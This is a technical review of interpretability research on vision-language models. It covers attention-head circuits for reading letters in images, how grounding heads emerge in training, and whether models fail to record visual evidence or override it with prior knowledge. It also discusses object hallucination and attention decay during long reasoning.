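| Patching, letter task | 32 | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Attention, letter task | 32 | 63.3% | 64.8% |
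| Attention, letter task | 100 | 65.3% | 93.4% |
| Attention, comic strips | 100 | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The comparison of queries favours patching, because the team chose the 32 patching heads for their response to copied queries. The comparison of values is fairer, and it showed that 100 heads chosen by attention did as well as the 32 chosen by patching, as long as both sets came from the same task.

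Measuring attention takes much less compute than patching, since a few ordinary runs give scores for every head at once. Those scores may be enough for redirecting a model's descriptions, but explaining an answer also requires patching, because a binding head acts at a word in the question and a search that starts from the last token will miss it.

### Keeping track of a list

Many questions have several answers. If a strip has six panels and four contain hearts, the question "What is the letter inside each heart?" requires four letters, and the model has to keep track of which hearts it has covered. It has to work this out again for each answer from the letters it has already written, because it can't keep updating a running record. What a token computes in one layer can reach later tokens only in higher layers, so a record updated after every answer would soon run out of layers.

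Gandikota and colleagues considered three forms that this progress might take. The model could count its answers, remember a set of finished panels, or keep a cursor, meaning a place in the image up to which it has finished. To tell these apart, they took a run that had just written the letters from panels 2 and 4 and copied its vector at the comma into another run. The other run had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and had not written anything yet. The three hypotheses predict different next answers:

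- if the vector holds a count of two, the model should skip two matching shapes and answer from panel 3;
- if it holds the set "2 and 4", the model should answer from panel 1, which is not in the set;
- if it holds the cursor "finished up to 4", the model should answer from panel 6.

In layers 13 to 18, the answer mostly came from panel 3. At layer 20, it came from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases and almost never from panel 1. The model apparently counts its answers before it forms the cursor.

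Here the binding heads help set the cursor at the last letter written. When the team had these heads read the keys of an image in which that letter had moved one panel to the right, the model continued from one panel further on in 84.2% of cases. The cursor follows the panel rather than the letter, since the model wrote the same letter again 95.8% of the time when the next matching panel contained it. Blocking attention from the comma to the last letter made the model repeat that letter in 67.8% of cases.

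The model then selects a panel, usually the nearest unwritten match to the right of the cursor. The team found no small group of heads that makes this selection. It seems to involve many heads in layers 20 to 25, and the gaze heads then read the result.

Choosing the next panel to read also seems to cause most of the model's own mistakes on longer lists. On strips of ten panels with seven matches, it wrote about three quarters of the lists without an error, and its most common error was skipping a match. In every skip, the binding heads still attended most to the panel of the last letter written, so the model had kept track of its place in the list. But the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers.

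### Photographs and other models

The letter task is artificial, and the panels might make it unusually easy to point to a place. But the same heads also worked, without a new search, on shapes scattered over a blank canvas and on shapes drawn over COCO photographs. With the photographs, copying the binding heads' outputs moved the pointer in 96.7% of cases.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is less complete. The team asked questions such as "What animals are in this image?" and kept the 64.4% of images for which the model's first two answers could be matched to labelled objects. Preventing the comma from attending to the first object's name made the model repeat that name in 79.6% of lists. At the comma, the gaze heads gave more attention per token to the object named next than to the one just named in 83.6% of lists. The binding heads attended more to the current object than to the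 next one in 85.5% of lists, but random heads did so in 69.4%. These attention results are consistent with the circuit, but they don't show that it produces the answers.

One test failed on photographs, where hiding the next object's region from the text left 70% of the lists unchanged, even when the team hid it in every layer. Information about the object had spread to other image tokens, as it did in the scatter plots and in LLaVA-1.5. Information about the letters had spread less in the panels, which is one reason the circuit was easier to trace there. The model listed panels from left to right, but in photographs it tended to name larger objects first.

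The team repeated its search for heads in three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. The first row of the table shows how often the answer followed the pointer after a patch, and the last shows how often it followed the copied cursor at the best layer. The other rows show how many answers were still correct after a knockout.

| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the binding heads' outputs | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
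| Block binding heads from the image | 12.0% | 57.5% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Block relay heads from the text | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100% |
| Block gaze heads from the image | 25.5% | 95.5% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Copy the cursor | 22% | 53% | 98.4% | 100% |

In models of every size, a small set of binding heads can move the pointer. The smallest model needs them, while the largest still gets every answer right when they are blocked. Larger models may have more backup routes, although the comparison is uneven because, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model's 16 relay heads are only 0.4% of its heads. Using only knockout on the largest model would have missed this circuit.

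The team also patched whole vectors and blocked attention in five models from other families. All five lost most of their correct answers when later tokens could not attend to the shape word. A single vector at the last token carried the pointer in LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, but less clearly in Gemma 3 and Idefics3. The three models that could do the list task, InternVL3, Gemma 3 and Pixtral, all showed a cursor. These results suggest that the steps are common, but the team did not search for heads in these models, so the results don't show whether other families use equally small sets of heads.

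### How complete is the circuit?

A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. To test whether it is complete, researchers can disable everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains:

faithfulness = (F circuit − F disabled) / (F full − F disabled)

F is a measure of performance, such as accuracy or a logit difference. The formula compares the circuit alone, the full model, and a baseline in which the circuit is disabled along with the rest of the model. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and a score of 0 means it performs no better than the baseline.

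Gandikota and colleagues did not test their whole circuit this way, but one of their experiments comes close. They hid the image from every text token except the shape word, and from every head at the colon except the 32 gaze heads. The model still answered 95.1% of the questions correctly. With 32 random heads in place of the gaze heads, it answered 4.8%. If we take that as the baseline and 100% as the full model's accuracy, the score is

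(95.1 − 4.8) / (100 − 4.8) = 0.95

This score measures only access to the image. It shows that two narrow points of access supply almost all the visual evidence the model needs. It doesn't show that the binding, relay and gaze heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model was still running, including thousands of connections between text tokens.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) argues that VLMs use different mechanisms for the same task when it is presented in images and in text. Testing this requires a faithful circuit for each version, because a component missing from an incomplete circuit could look like a real difference. Researchers can then count the components that the circuits share. They can also run the image version with the text circuit, because different heads might do equivalent work.

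Gandikota and colleagues also tried the list task with text. They replaced the strip with sentences such as "Panel 1: a star with the letter G" and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same question without an image. Copying the comma's vector made the model skip a panel in 86% of cases, compared with 91% for images. They searched again and found 16 heads that set the cursor from text, seven of which were among the 16 binding heads found with images. We would expect only about one shared head by chance, even if both searches had been confined to the seven layers that contain the binding heads.

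The two sets overlap, but most of their heads differ. Some of the difference may come from the methods, because the team found the binding heads by copying outputs at the shape word and the text heads by changing keys at the answer. It is also unclear whether the model had this mechanism before it learned to process images, because Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, listed the letters correctly only 32% of the time, too rarely for a useful test.

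### How grounding heads emerge in training

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when attention heads that link words to a scene first appear. They trained small models from scratch and compared copies saved at different points in training. Their simplest experiment used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include descriptions of what is happening around the child. Every word had one token for descriptions and an unrelated token for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" refers to the same thing in both.

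To measure this learning, the team used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. For each spoken word, they calculated

gain = average surprisal with another object in the scene − surprisal with the matching object

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.10 when the scene contains a book and 0.02 when it contains a toy instead, the gain is ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6. In transformers, the gain grew during training. At first it was largest for words that often appeared together in descriptions and speech, but this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing. Simple co-occurrence therefore can't explain all of the gain.

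The team then looked for what it calls aggregate heads, which carry information from the object in the scene to the token just before the spoken word. It scored each connection by multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss, and counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its total score was on the connection from the object to that token. A 12-layer transformer had almost no such heads after 500 training steps and about seven after 20,000, mostly in the middle layers. Setting their outputs to zero at 20,000 steps raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while doing the same to random heads gave 4.76.

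In a second experiment, each scene was a photograph that a frozen vision encoder turned into image tokens. The team created mismatches by repainting the object with an image generator. The new models also developed aggregate heads, which the team now defined as heads that get at least 70% of their image-to-text score from the object's bounding box.

| Training steps | Aggregate heads | Surprisal, no heads disabled | Random heads disabled | Aggregate heads disabled |
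|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32.3 | 9.21 | 9.95 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 35.6 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 9.42 |
| 300,000 | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

After 20,000 training steps, the models already had about as many aggregate heads as they would have later, but disabling those heads did no more harm than disabling random ones. They began to affect the answer only with further training, so counting heads by attention score alone would date the mechanism too early.

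Gandikota and Bau suggest that frozen encoders prevent gaze heads from forming. Wu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, but their models still developed aggregate heads, which carry visual evidence from an object to a word. Freezing the encoder therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless it affects gaze heads in a way that it doesn't affect aggregate heads. The experiments also differ because Wu and colleagues trained the language model from scratch and used no separate connector. They found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but did not test whether disabling them changed the model's answers.

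## Telling evidence that was never recorded from evidence that was overridden

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to record the colour, or recorded it and still followed its prior. The logits can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "yellow" is −4 for an ordinary yellow banana. If the difference is still about −4 for the blue one, no usable evidence of the new colour has reached the output, and a probe on the banana's image tokens can help show where it was lost. If the difference rises to −1, the evidence has reached the output but was too weak to outweigh the prior.

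To find out whether visual evidence more often goes unrecorded or is overridden, researchers can compare a model's right and wrong answers. They measure how well the evidence can be decoded from the model's internal vectors, then how strongly it influences the output relative to competing signals.

### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues made both comparisons for ten VLMs in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). They used images from Visual-CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025). It contains original images and versions altered to contradict common knowledge. The colour set has 493 examples, such as a blue banana, and the size set has 727 examples that reverse the usual size relation between objects.

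The team applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. For each of the two competing answers, they took the highest logit among six written forms, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". They then found the first layer at which the visual answer overtook the prior answer and stayed ahead. On average, this crossover happened 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus-Pro and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B. Models with similar crossover depths could still differ in how often the visual answer was ahead at the final layer. In colour conflicts, it was ahead 96% of the time for LLaVA-OneVision, which had its crossover at 60%, but only 58% of the time for InternVL2-8B, which had its crossover at 66%.

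To measure how strongly a model had encoded the change of colour, the team calculated

distance = ‖h_altered − h_original‖

where the two vectors come from runs on the altered and original images, three quarters of the way to the crossover layer. They also trained linear probes at ten depths. The table shows the results for the seven smaller models, with "visual" for examples where the visual answer had the higher final logit and "prior" for the rest.

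| Model | Prior ahead (of 493) | Average distance, visual ÷ prior | Probe AUC at 10% depth | Probe confidence, visual / prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 212 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 137 | 1.02 | 0.995 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 136 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 59 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
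| BLIP-2 | 32 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.89 / 0.92 |

The probes worked well from an early layer, and they were about equally confident whether or not the visual answer won. In the pooled set of 3,451 results from these models, the distance predicted which answer would win with an AUC of only 0.528, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the seven models, success had a rank correlation of 0.198 with average distance and a correlation of 0.847 with the final logit gap.

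The visual answer won more often in larger versions of the weaker models. It won 87% of the time in InternVL2-26B, compared with 58% in the smaller version, and 96% in Qwen2-VL-72B, compared with 75%. When these larger models failed, they still encoded the difference between the images about as strongly as when they succeeded. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models usually record the colour, and that errors arise in what they call arbitration, the contest between visual evidence and the prior.

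### How far the colour results go

The correlation of 0.847 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. The team counted an example as a success if the visual answer had the higher logit at the final layer, so a model's success rate is the share of its examples with a positive gap. That share will usually be larger in models with larger gaps, whatever causes the errors, so the correlation mostly shows that the visual answer had the lower logit in the failures.

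The low correlation for encoding strength doesn't rule out a real relationship either. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. The distances also depend on the scale of each model's internal vectors, and they ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT to 179 in DeepSeek-Janus-Pro. These differences in scale also affect the pooled AUC, unless the distances were rescaled within each model, which the paper doesn't mention.

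Comparisons within each model avoid the problem of scale and support the conclusion better. In six of the ten models, the distances did not differ significantly between successes and failures, and in three others they were larger in failures. In the tenth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average distance was 20% larger in successes, so weak encoding may have contributed to some of its 33 failures.

However, some of these "failures" may have been correct answers. In InternVL2-8B, the prior had the higher logit in 43% of the conflicts. Yet in a later experiment on 293 of the same images, the model's accuracy was 83.6% before any intervention. If it was equally accurate on the other images, more than half of its 212 failures would have counted as correct.

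One possible reason is that the logit lens compared words the model was not about to write. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the visual answer ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the final layer. The next word may have been "The", as in "The banana is blue", with the colour decided a few words later. The rank also depends on how many written forms of the answer are used. BLIP-2's visual answer moved from an average rank of 170 to about 3 when the team used six forms instead of one.

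It is also unclear what the probes learned. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe them as classifying the visual attribute, but say in their limitations section that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. If the probes only separated altered images from originals, they could have used traces of the editing. To show that a model has recorded blue, a probe should identify blue on objects absent from its training data, including objects that are naturally blue.

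Even a good colour probe may use information that the backbone can't use. If the probe works equally well whether the model answers correctly or incorrectly, an encoder failure is less likely, but the evidence could still have been lost before it reached the last token.

The conflicts also cover a narrow range. The images are synthetic, and an unusual colour over a whole object is easier to record than a faint crack or a small digit. When the team reworded the colour questions for three models, the same answer stayed ahead in 93.9% of cases. But when they changed "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement was 48–54%, close to chance, which suggests that the models were partly matching keywords. The size results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models recorded the objects' sizes.

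### What the patches add

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the layers around the crossover affect the answer. They ran nine of the models on 100 altered images each and copied in vectors from runs on the original images, usually one or two layers before the average crossover. Copying the vectors at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the visual answer to the prior, while copying only the last token's vector changed 0–1%.

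The first result follows almost entirely from the method. Because the patch replaces the vectors at every position with those from the yellow-banana run, the later layers continue that run. Nothing from the blue-banana run survives, at least for the first word of the answer, so the model should answer "yellow" whichever layer the researchers patch. The team found no patches that changed the answer from the prior to the visual one and takes this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But there was little reason to expect "blue" from a patch that supplies a yellow banana.

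Patching only the image tokens changed 51–84% of answers, while patching only the text changed at most 2%. So at these layers, the evidence that determined the answer was still mostly in the image tokens. Qwen2-VL-7B was a partial exception, since patching its image tokens changed 57% of answers but patching everything changed 82%.

The last-token result fits this picture, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that last-token patching fails in VLMs. Cui and colleagues found that patching the last token changed Qwen2-VL-7B's colour answers from layer 23 onwards but had no effect up to layer 19. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues appear to have patched this model at layer 18, before the colour had reached the last token.

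These patches mainly remove evidence from runs in which the model gave the visual answer. They show where successful runs keep the colour, but not what overrides it in failed runs. To find what overrides it, researchers need to change a suspected component in a run where the model followed the prior and check whether the model switches to the visual answer.

### When an encoder outperforms the model built on it

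In the blue banana example, the image conflicts with prior knowledge about bananas. A model can also neglect visual evidence when no such knowledge competes with it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared full VLMs with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks that need little outside knowledge.

They joined each of four encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels) to the language model Vicuna with a trained connector. The encoders and Vicuna stayed frozen, so each full model and its encoder readout started from the same vectors. In the matching tasks, one image had a marked point and the other had four points labelled A to D. The readout chose the labelled point whose encoder vector was most similar to the marked point's. For depth, the readout was a small network trained on the encoder's output. The table gives the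 range of accuracies across the four encoders.

| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match corresponding object parts | 38–54% | 23–30% | 30–32% | 25% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 53–82% | 17–29% | 24–25% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25–41% | 15–18% | 15–17% | 25% |
| Choose the closer object | 84–89% | 62–66% | 59–62% | 50% |
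| Match art styles | 68–76% | 43–54% | 43–45% | 50% |
| Find the different 3D object | 48–60% | 31–33% | 31% | 25–33% |

The full models did little better with the image than with a blank one, and on some tasks they did worse. DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the full model built on it was never the best. Ranking encoders by the accuracy of complete VLMs can therefore be misleading.

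The connector and the backbone did not seem to destroy the evidence. When Fu and colleagues applied the same readouts to the image tokens after the connector and inside Vicuna, accuracy mostly held up. The largest drops came at Vicuna's final layer, where the features from DINOv2 became much worse for matching functions and art styles. The text positions can attend to the image tokens in all the earlier layers, so this late drop can't explain most of the errors.

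Fu and colleagues first trained one to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of a task, which helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also increased attention to the marked points and made the model rely less on its usual answer letters. They conclude that the language model's ability to use visual information is the main bottleneck.

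The comparison gives the encoder an easier task, though, as did the art-style test in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. Here the readout receives the locations of the labelled points, while the full model has to find the points and read their labels. Some of the gap could therefore come from the full model failing to read the labels.

Another limitation is that Vicuna, the language model, was frozen and had never been trained to process image tokens. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained more of the system together, also performed worse than their own encoders' readouts, so freezing the language model can't explain the whole gap.

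These failures also differ from the blue-banana errors. Fu and colleagues found that the models chose each letter from A to D about as often with blank images as with real ones, and infer that the models ignore the images. Similar totals don't prove this, because a model could choose A on 60% of questions in both conditions but on different questions. But together with near-chance accuracy, the totals suggest that a preference for certain letters determines many answers when the backbone fails to extract the relevant comparison. The visual evidence in these cases is better described as unused than as overridden.

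### Attention to the right region

Attention maps offer another way to compare right and wrong answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer, and compared the attention on tokens inside and outside that region in each layer. The deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence even when the model answered incorrectly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this pattern appeared around layers 16 to 26.

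The attention was fairly precise. In six models, a random token from the marked region received more attention than a random token from elsewhere 79–85% of the time, after the team selected the best tenth of each model's layers and cleaned up isolated peaks. These figures include both questions the models answered correctly and questions they got wrong.

The paper describes models that attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly as "seeing but not believing". But the experiment measures only where attention falls, and attention on a blurred digit doesn't show that its image token records which digit it is. As the misread letters in Qwen3-VL-8B showed, the right heads can attend to the right panel while the model reports a Q as an O. Such misreadings are likely in the four datasets used for these precision figures, which consist largely of questions about text in documents, receipts and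 photographs.

One of the paper's examples looks more like an override. A model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver" although the image did not support the link, probably because the two often occur together in its training text. A probe for the printed words, applied separately to right and wrong answers, would distinguish such cases from misread text. Without that probe, the attention results mainly show that many errors occur even though the model attended to the right part of the image.

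### Attention heads that favour the prior

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) identifies attention heads that promote answers based on the prior. Disabling all of these heads at once changed 68–96% of the answers that had followed the prior, depending on the model, and left most visual answers intact. Patching a single head changed between 26.9% and 74.0% of visual answers to the prior, while the reverse change occurred in at most 2.6% of cases.

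The paper concludes that models follow visual evidence by default and that the prior has to override it actively. This supports an override more directly than the colour probes do. If disabling a few heads makes a model give the visual answer, the model must have recorded the evidence, and the evidence must still have a route to the output. Increasing attention to the image might be unnecessary in such a case.

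MLP layers seem to have a smaller role. Disabling the MLP layers that promote the prior changed 11–74% of prior answers and at most 1.4% of visual ones. The 74% came from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, where disabling the heads changed 84.9%. PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT had no such MLP layers. The paper suggests that attention heads determine whether the model answers from the image or the prior, and that MLP layers then strengthen the prior answer.

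The asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers choose the heads. When they chose them using a second contrast, disabling the promoting heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of visual answers. At the upper end of that range, visual answers also depend considerably on a particular set of heads, so it is harder to treat vision as a default that needs no special components.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), the influences of visual evidence and prior knowledge were more balanced. Its dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, contains unusual images that conflict with common knowledge. The paper found two small groups of attention heads in the upper layers, one supporting the visual answer and the other supporting the prior. Intervening on these heads could shift answers towards either one. The heads that supported the visual answer attended to the unusual part of the image, and their attention located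 it more precisely than gradient-based methods did.

Both papers find that certain heads strengthen the prior and that changing them can change the answer. They disagree about whether visual evidence needs its own specialised heads to override the prior. Part of the difference may come from the data, because reporting an object's plain colour could depend less on a few heads than recognising what is odd about a scene does. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* also searched only for attention heads acting at the last token, and the circuit for reading letters showed that this kind of search can miss earlier steps at the question's words.

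### Two groups of components in object hallucination

Liu and colleagues looked for components that override visual evidence in a different kind of error, object hallucination. They used the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image. For example, a model might be asked whether there is a fork in a photograph that shows only a plate. If it says "yes", it has hallucinated the fork.

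The team used the noise-based patching described earlier to measure how far restoring each attention or MLP layer moved the output towards the correct answer. Layers with a larger effect in correct answers than in hallucinations formed what the team calls the visual grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect in hallucinations formed the hallucination pathway.

Each of the five VLMs had between 26 and 48 such components. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the hallucination components mostly in early layers and at both ends of the network. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the strongest grounding component was one of the cross-attention layers that bring in the image. This is evidence that the method finds parts that handle visual information.

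The table shows the average effect of restoring a single component on a separate test. A positive number means the component favoured the correct answer.

| Model | Grounding components, correct answers | Grounding components, hallucinations | Hallucination components, correct answers | Hallucination components, hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
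| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

In every model, the grounding components favoured the correct answer when the model was right and the wrong one when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues infer that, in the hallucinations, the prior had taken over the components that normally carry visual evidence, and that the evidence itself was not missing or weak.

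The sign change doesn't establish this, because the way the team grouped the examples makes a sign change likely anyway. In a hallucination, the undamaged run favours "yes", so a component that passes on information from that run will tend to push the corrupted run towards "yes" too. This would happen whether the prior had taken over the component or the component was accurately passing on a faulty signal from the encoder, for example because a spoon handle looks like a fork. Probing the relevant image tokens for the fork could help separate these explanations.

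The name "hallucination pathway" also fits the results poorly. In four of the five models, these components slightly favoured the correct answer during hallucinations, and in all five they worked against the correct answer when the model was right. So their average effect was often to oppose the answer the model was about to give. The logit lens showed a similar pattern in four models.

The components within each pathway overlapped considerably. To measure this, the team restored a whole pathway at once and calculated

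ratio = |effect of the whole pathway| / sum of |effects of its components|

The ratio would be 1 if components contributed independently and in the same direction. It averaged 0.32 and did not exceed 0.69 for any pathway in any model. Duplicated information may explain some of the shortfall, but components that push in opposite directions also lower the ratio, because their effects cancel when the team restores them together.

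Disabling the pathways shows more clearly that they have different roles. Disabling all the grounding components reduced accuracy to 50–51% in every model, the same as guessing. Weakening the hallucination components reduced false "yes" answers but did not improve accuracy, so the models must also have missed more objects that were present. The hallucination components may influence how readily a model says "yes" without representing an object that isn't there.

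The hallucination study and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* agree that the components that support visual answers are at least partly separate from those that push the model towards unsupported ones. During an error in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, the visual evidence remains available but other heads override it, whereas in the hallucination study, the components that usually support the correct answer support the wrong one. The components are also hard to compare across the two studies because Liu and colleagues patched whole attention layers, each of which may contain heads with opposite effects.

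### Errors that remain perceptual

Some errors still seem to begin with a weak visual representation. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, SigLIP's readout for matching parts with the same function was 24.8% accurate, about chance for a choice among four points. The readout may have used a poor rule, but its result gives no sign that the encoder recorded evidence that the backbone then neglected. InternVL also failed on tasks where its encoder's readout did poorly, so its language model could not make up for the weak representation.

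Resizing probably also causes some errors by removing small details, and CLIP's confusions between colours and shapes may also begin in the encoder. Errors in reading scatter-plot coordinates probably begin after the encoder, since probes could recover the coordinates perfectly from its output.

A wrong answer about an unusual image doesn't show why the model got it wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer about a classic visual illusion even after an edit has changed the correct answer. It lists language priors as one cause, along with low resolution, weak cross-attention and visual representations that mix several properties. Enlarging the edited part and probing for the edit, as in the earlier test for small letters, could help separate these causes.

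Errors about attributes are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues weakened the same hallucination components on AMBER, a benchmark that separates errors about objects, relations and attributes. False answers about relations fell by 36–47% in three of the five models. False answers about attributes fell by 23% in Llama-3.2-Vision and 17% in InternVL3-8B, but hardly changed or rose slightly in the other three. The team suggests that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features.

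But colour is an attribute too, and the blue-banana experiments suggest that models often record it even when they answer from the prior. The components that favour "yes" for a missing fork may differ from the heads that favour "yellow" for a banana. Attributes also vary in how hard they are to record, so a model could override the colour of a large banana and miss the colour of a distant traffic light. Probing each attribute separately on the images the model gets wrong would show whether imprecise features are the cause.

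## Measuring the loss of visual evidence during long answers and reasoning

Most of the experiments so far looked at one-word answers. A longer answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T requires many predictions, and each depends on everything the model has already written:

P(answer | image, question) = Πₖ P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, image, question)

As an answer grows, its text competes with the image for attention, and early mistakes stay in the sequence. If the model writes "the banana is yellow" about a blue banana, that sentence makes later words such as "ripe" more likely, even if the image tokens still encode the color blue.

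Longer outputs also seem to need more from the image. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) stopped processing image tokens at a chosen depth in the model. When processing stopped early, models did worse if they reasoned before answering than if they answered in a single token. Reasoning draws on the image at many steps instead of once. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also gives examples in which Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about images, did worse with more reasoning.

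### Attention to the evidence during reasoning

*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) measured how attention to the relevant part of an image changes as a model reasons. It tested three models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The models answered 300 questions from each of MathVista (mathematics with diagrams and charts), HallusionBench (images altered to induce hallucinations) and MMMU-Pro. Two annotators drew boxes around every region a model would need to see to answer correctly.

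The evidence score for output token t is

E(t) = (1/|L|) Σₗ Σᵥ aₗ(t, v)

Here aₗ(t, v) is the attention from token t to image token v in layer l, averaged over heads. The sums run over a chosen set of layers L and over the image tokens inside the boxes.

Raghu and Pandev chose the layers using 100 other images with marked evidence. For each layer, they calculated how often a token inside the marked region received more attention than one outside it. Layers 0 to 5 scored highest in both Qwen models, at about 75–77%, while layers 15 to 20 scored highest in GLM. This fits the models' designs, since Qwen3-VL adds image features in its first layers and GLM takes in the image only at the input. If they had used the same layers for every model, they would have measured the wrong layers in at least one.

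The layers whose attention best matches the evidence may not be the ones that supply it to the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B's letter-reading circuit, the 32 heads that read the image were in layers 19 to 34. Average attention across all heads in layers 0 to 5 could fall even if those later heads kept reading the image.

The team measured attention at seven points, from the first token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer. The table compares the first and last points. Its final column shows how total attention to the image during reasoning differed between wrong and right answers, as a difference in means divided by the standard deviation. A negative number means that wrong answers had less attention.

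| Model and benchmark | Share of attention on the image, start → end | Fall in attention to the image | Fall in attention to the evidence | Wrong minus right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MathVista | 9.5% → 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, HallusionBench | 12.5% → 4.4% | 64.6% | 56.8% | −1.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MMMU-Pro | 8.2% → 1.2% | 85.4% | 84.2% | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVista | 11.5% → 1.5% | 86.8% | 85.7% | −0.11 |
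| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 17.2% → 3.8% | 78.0% | 77.8% | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU-Pro | 9.9% → 0.9% | 90.9% | 89.7% | −0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V, MathVista | 13.3% → 4.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% | +0.01 |
| GLM-4.6V, HallusionBench | 14.1% → 1.7% | 88.2% | 90.8% | −0.89 |
| GLM-4.6V, MMMU-Pro | 9.1% → 1.6% | 82.4% | 78.8% | −0.51 |

Attention to the evidence fell by more than half in all nine rows. (The paper's main text gives the smallest fall as 53.3%, apparently calculated from rounded values.) In eight of the rows, attention to the whole image fell by nearly the same percentage, so the evidence kept about the same share of attention to the image. This suggests a general decline, although Raghu and Pandev call it specific to the evidence.

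Much of this decline could come from the growing length of the text. Suppose a sequence has 144 image tokens and 36 text tokens, and a head attends equally to all of them. The image gets 144/180, or 80%, of the attention. After the model has written 540 more tokens, the image gets 144/720, or 20%. Its share has fallen by three quarters, although the head treats image tokens exactly as before. A relative measure corrects for this:

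relative attention = average attention per image token / average attention per token

In the example, this ratio is 1 at both points. Raghu and Pandev reported absolute attention, so their results can't separate dilution from a change in how the model treats the image.

### Low attention and wrong answers

The link between attention to the image and errors depended on the benchmark. On HallusionBench, wrong answers had less attention to the image than correct ones throughout the reasoning. On MathVista, they began with more and usually ended with less, so the totals hardly differed. By the last answer token, wrong answers had less attention to the image in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. This difference was statistically significant in five combinations according to the paper's table, but in seven according to its text. These comparisons use attention to the whole image, so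 they don't directly test whether a larger fall in attention to the evidence predicts an error.

Uncertainty about the next word was a better predictor. Raghu and Pandev calculated its entropy at each step,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the 20 likeliest next tokens. Average entropy over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations. The team then trained simple predictors of correctness on one benchmark and tested them on another. Adding image attention to entropy improved the predictions in only four of 18 such tests.

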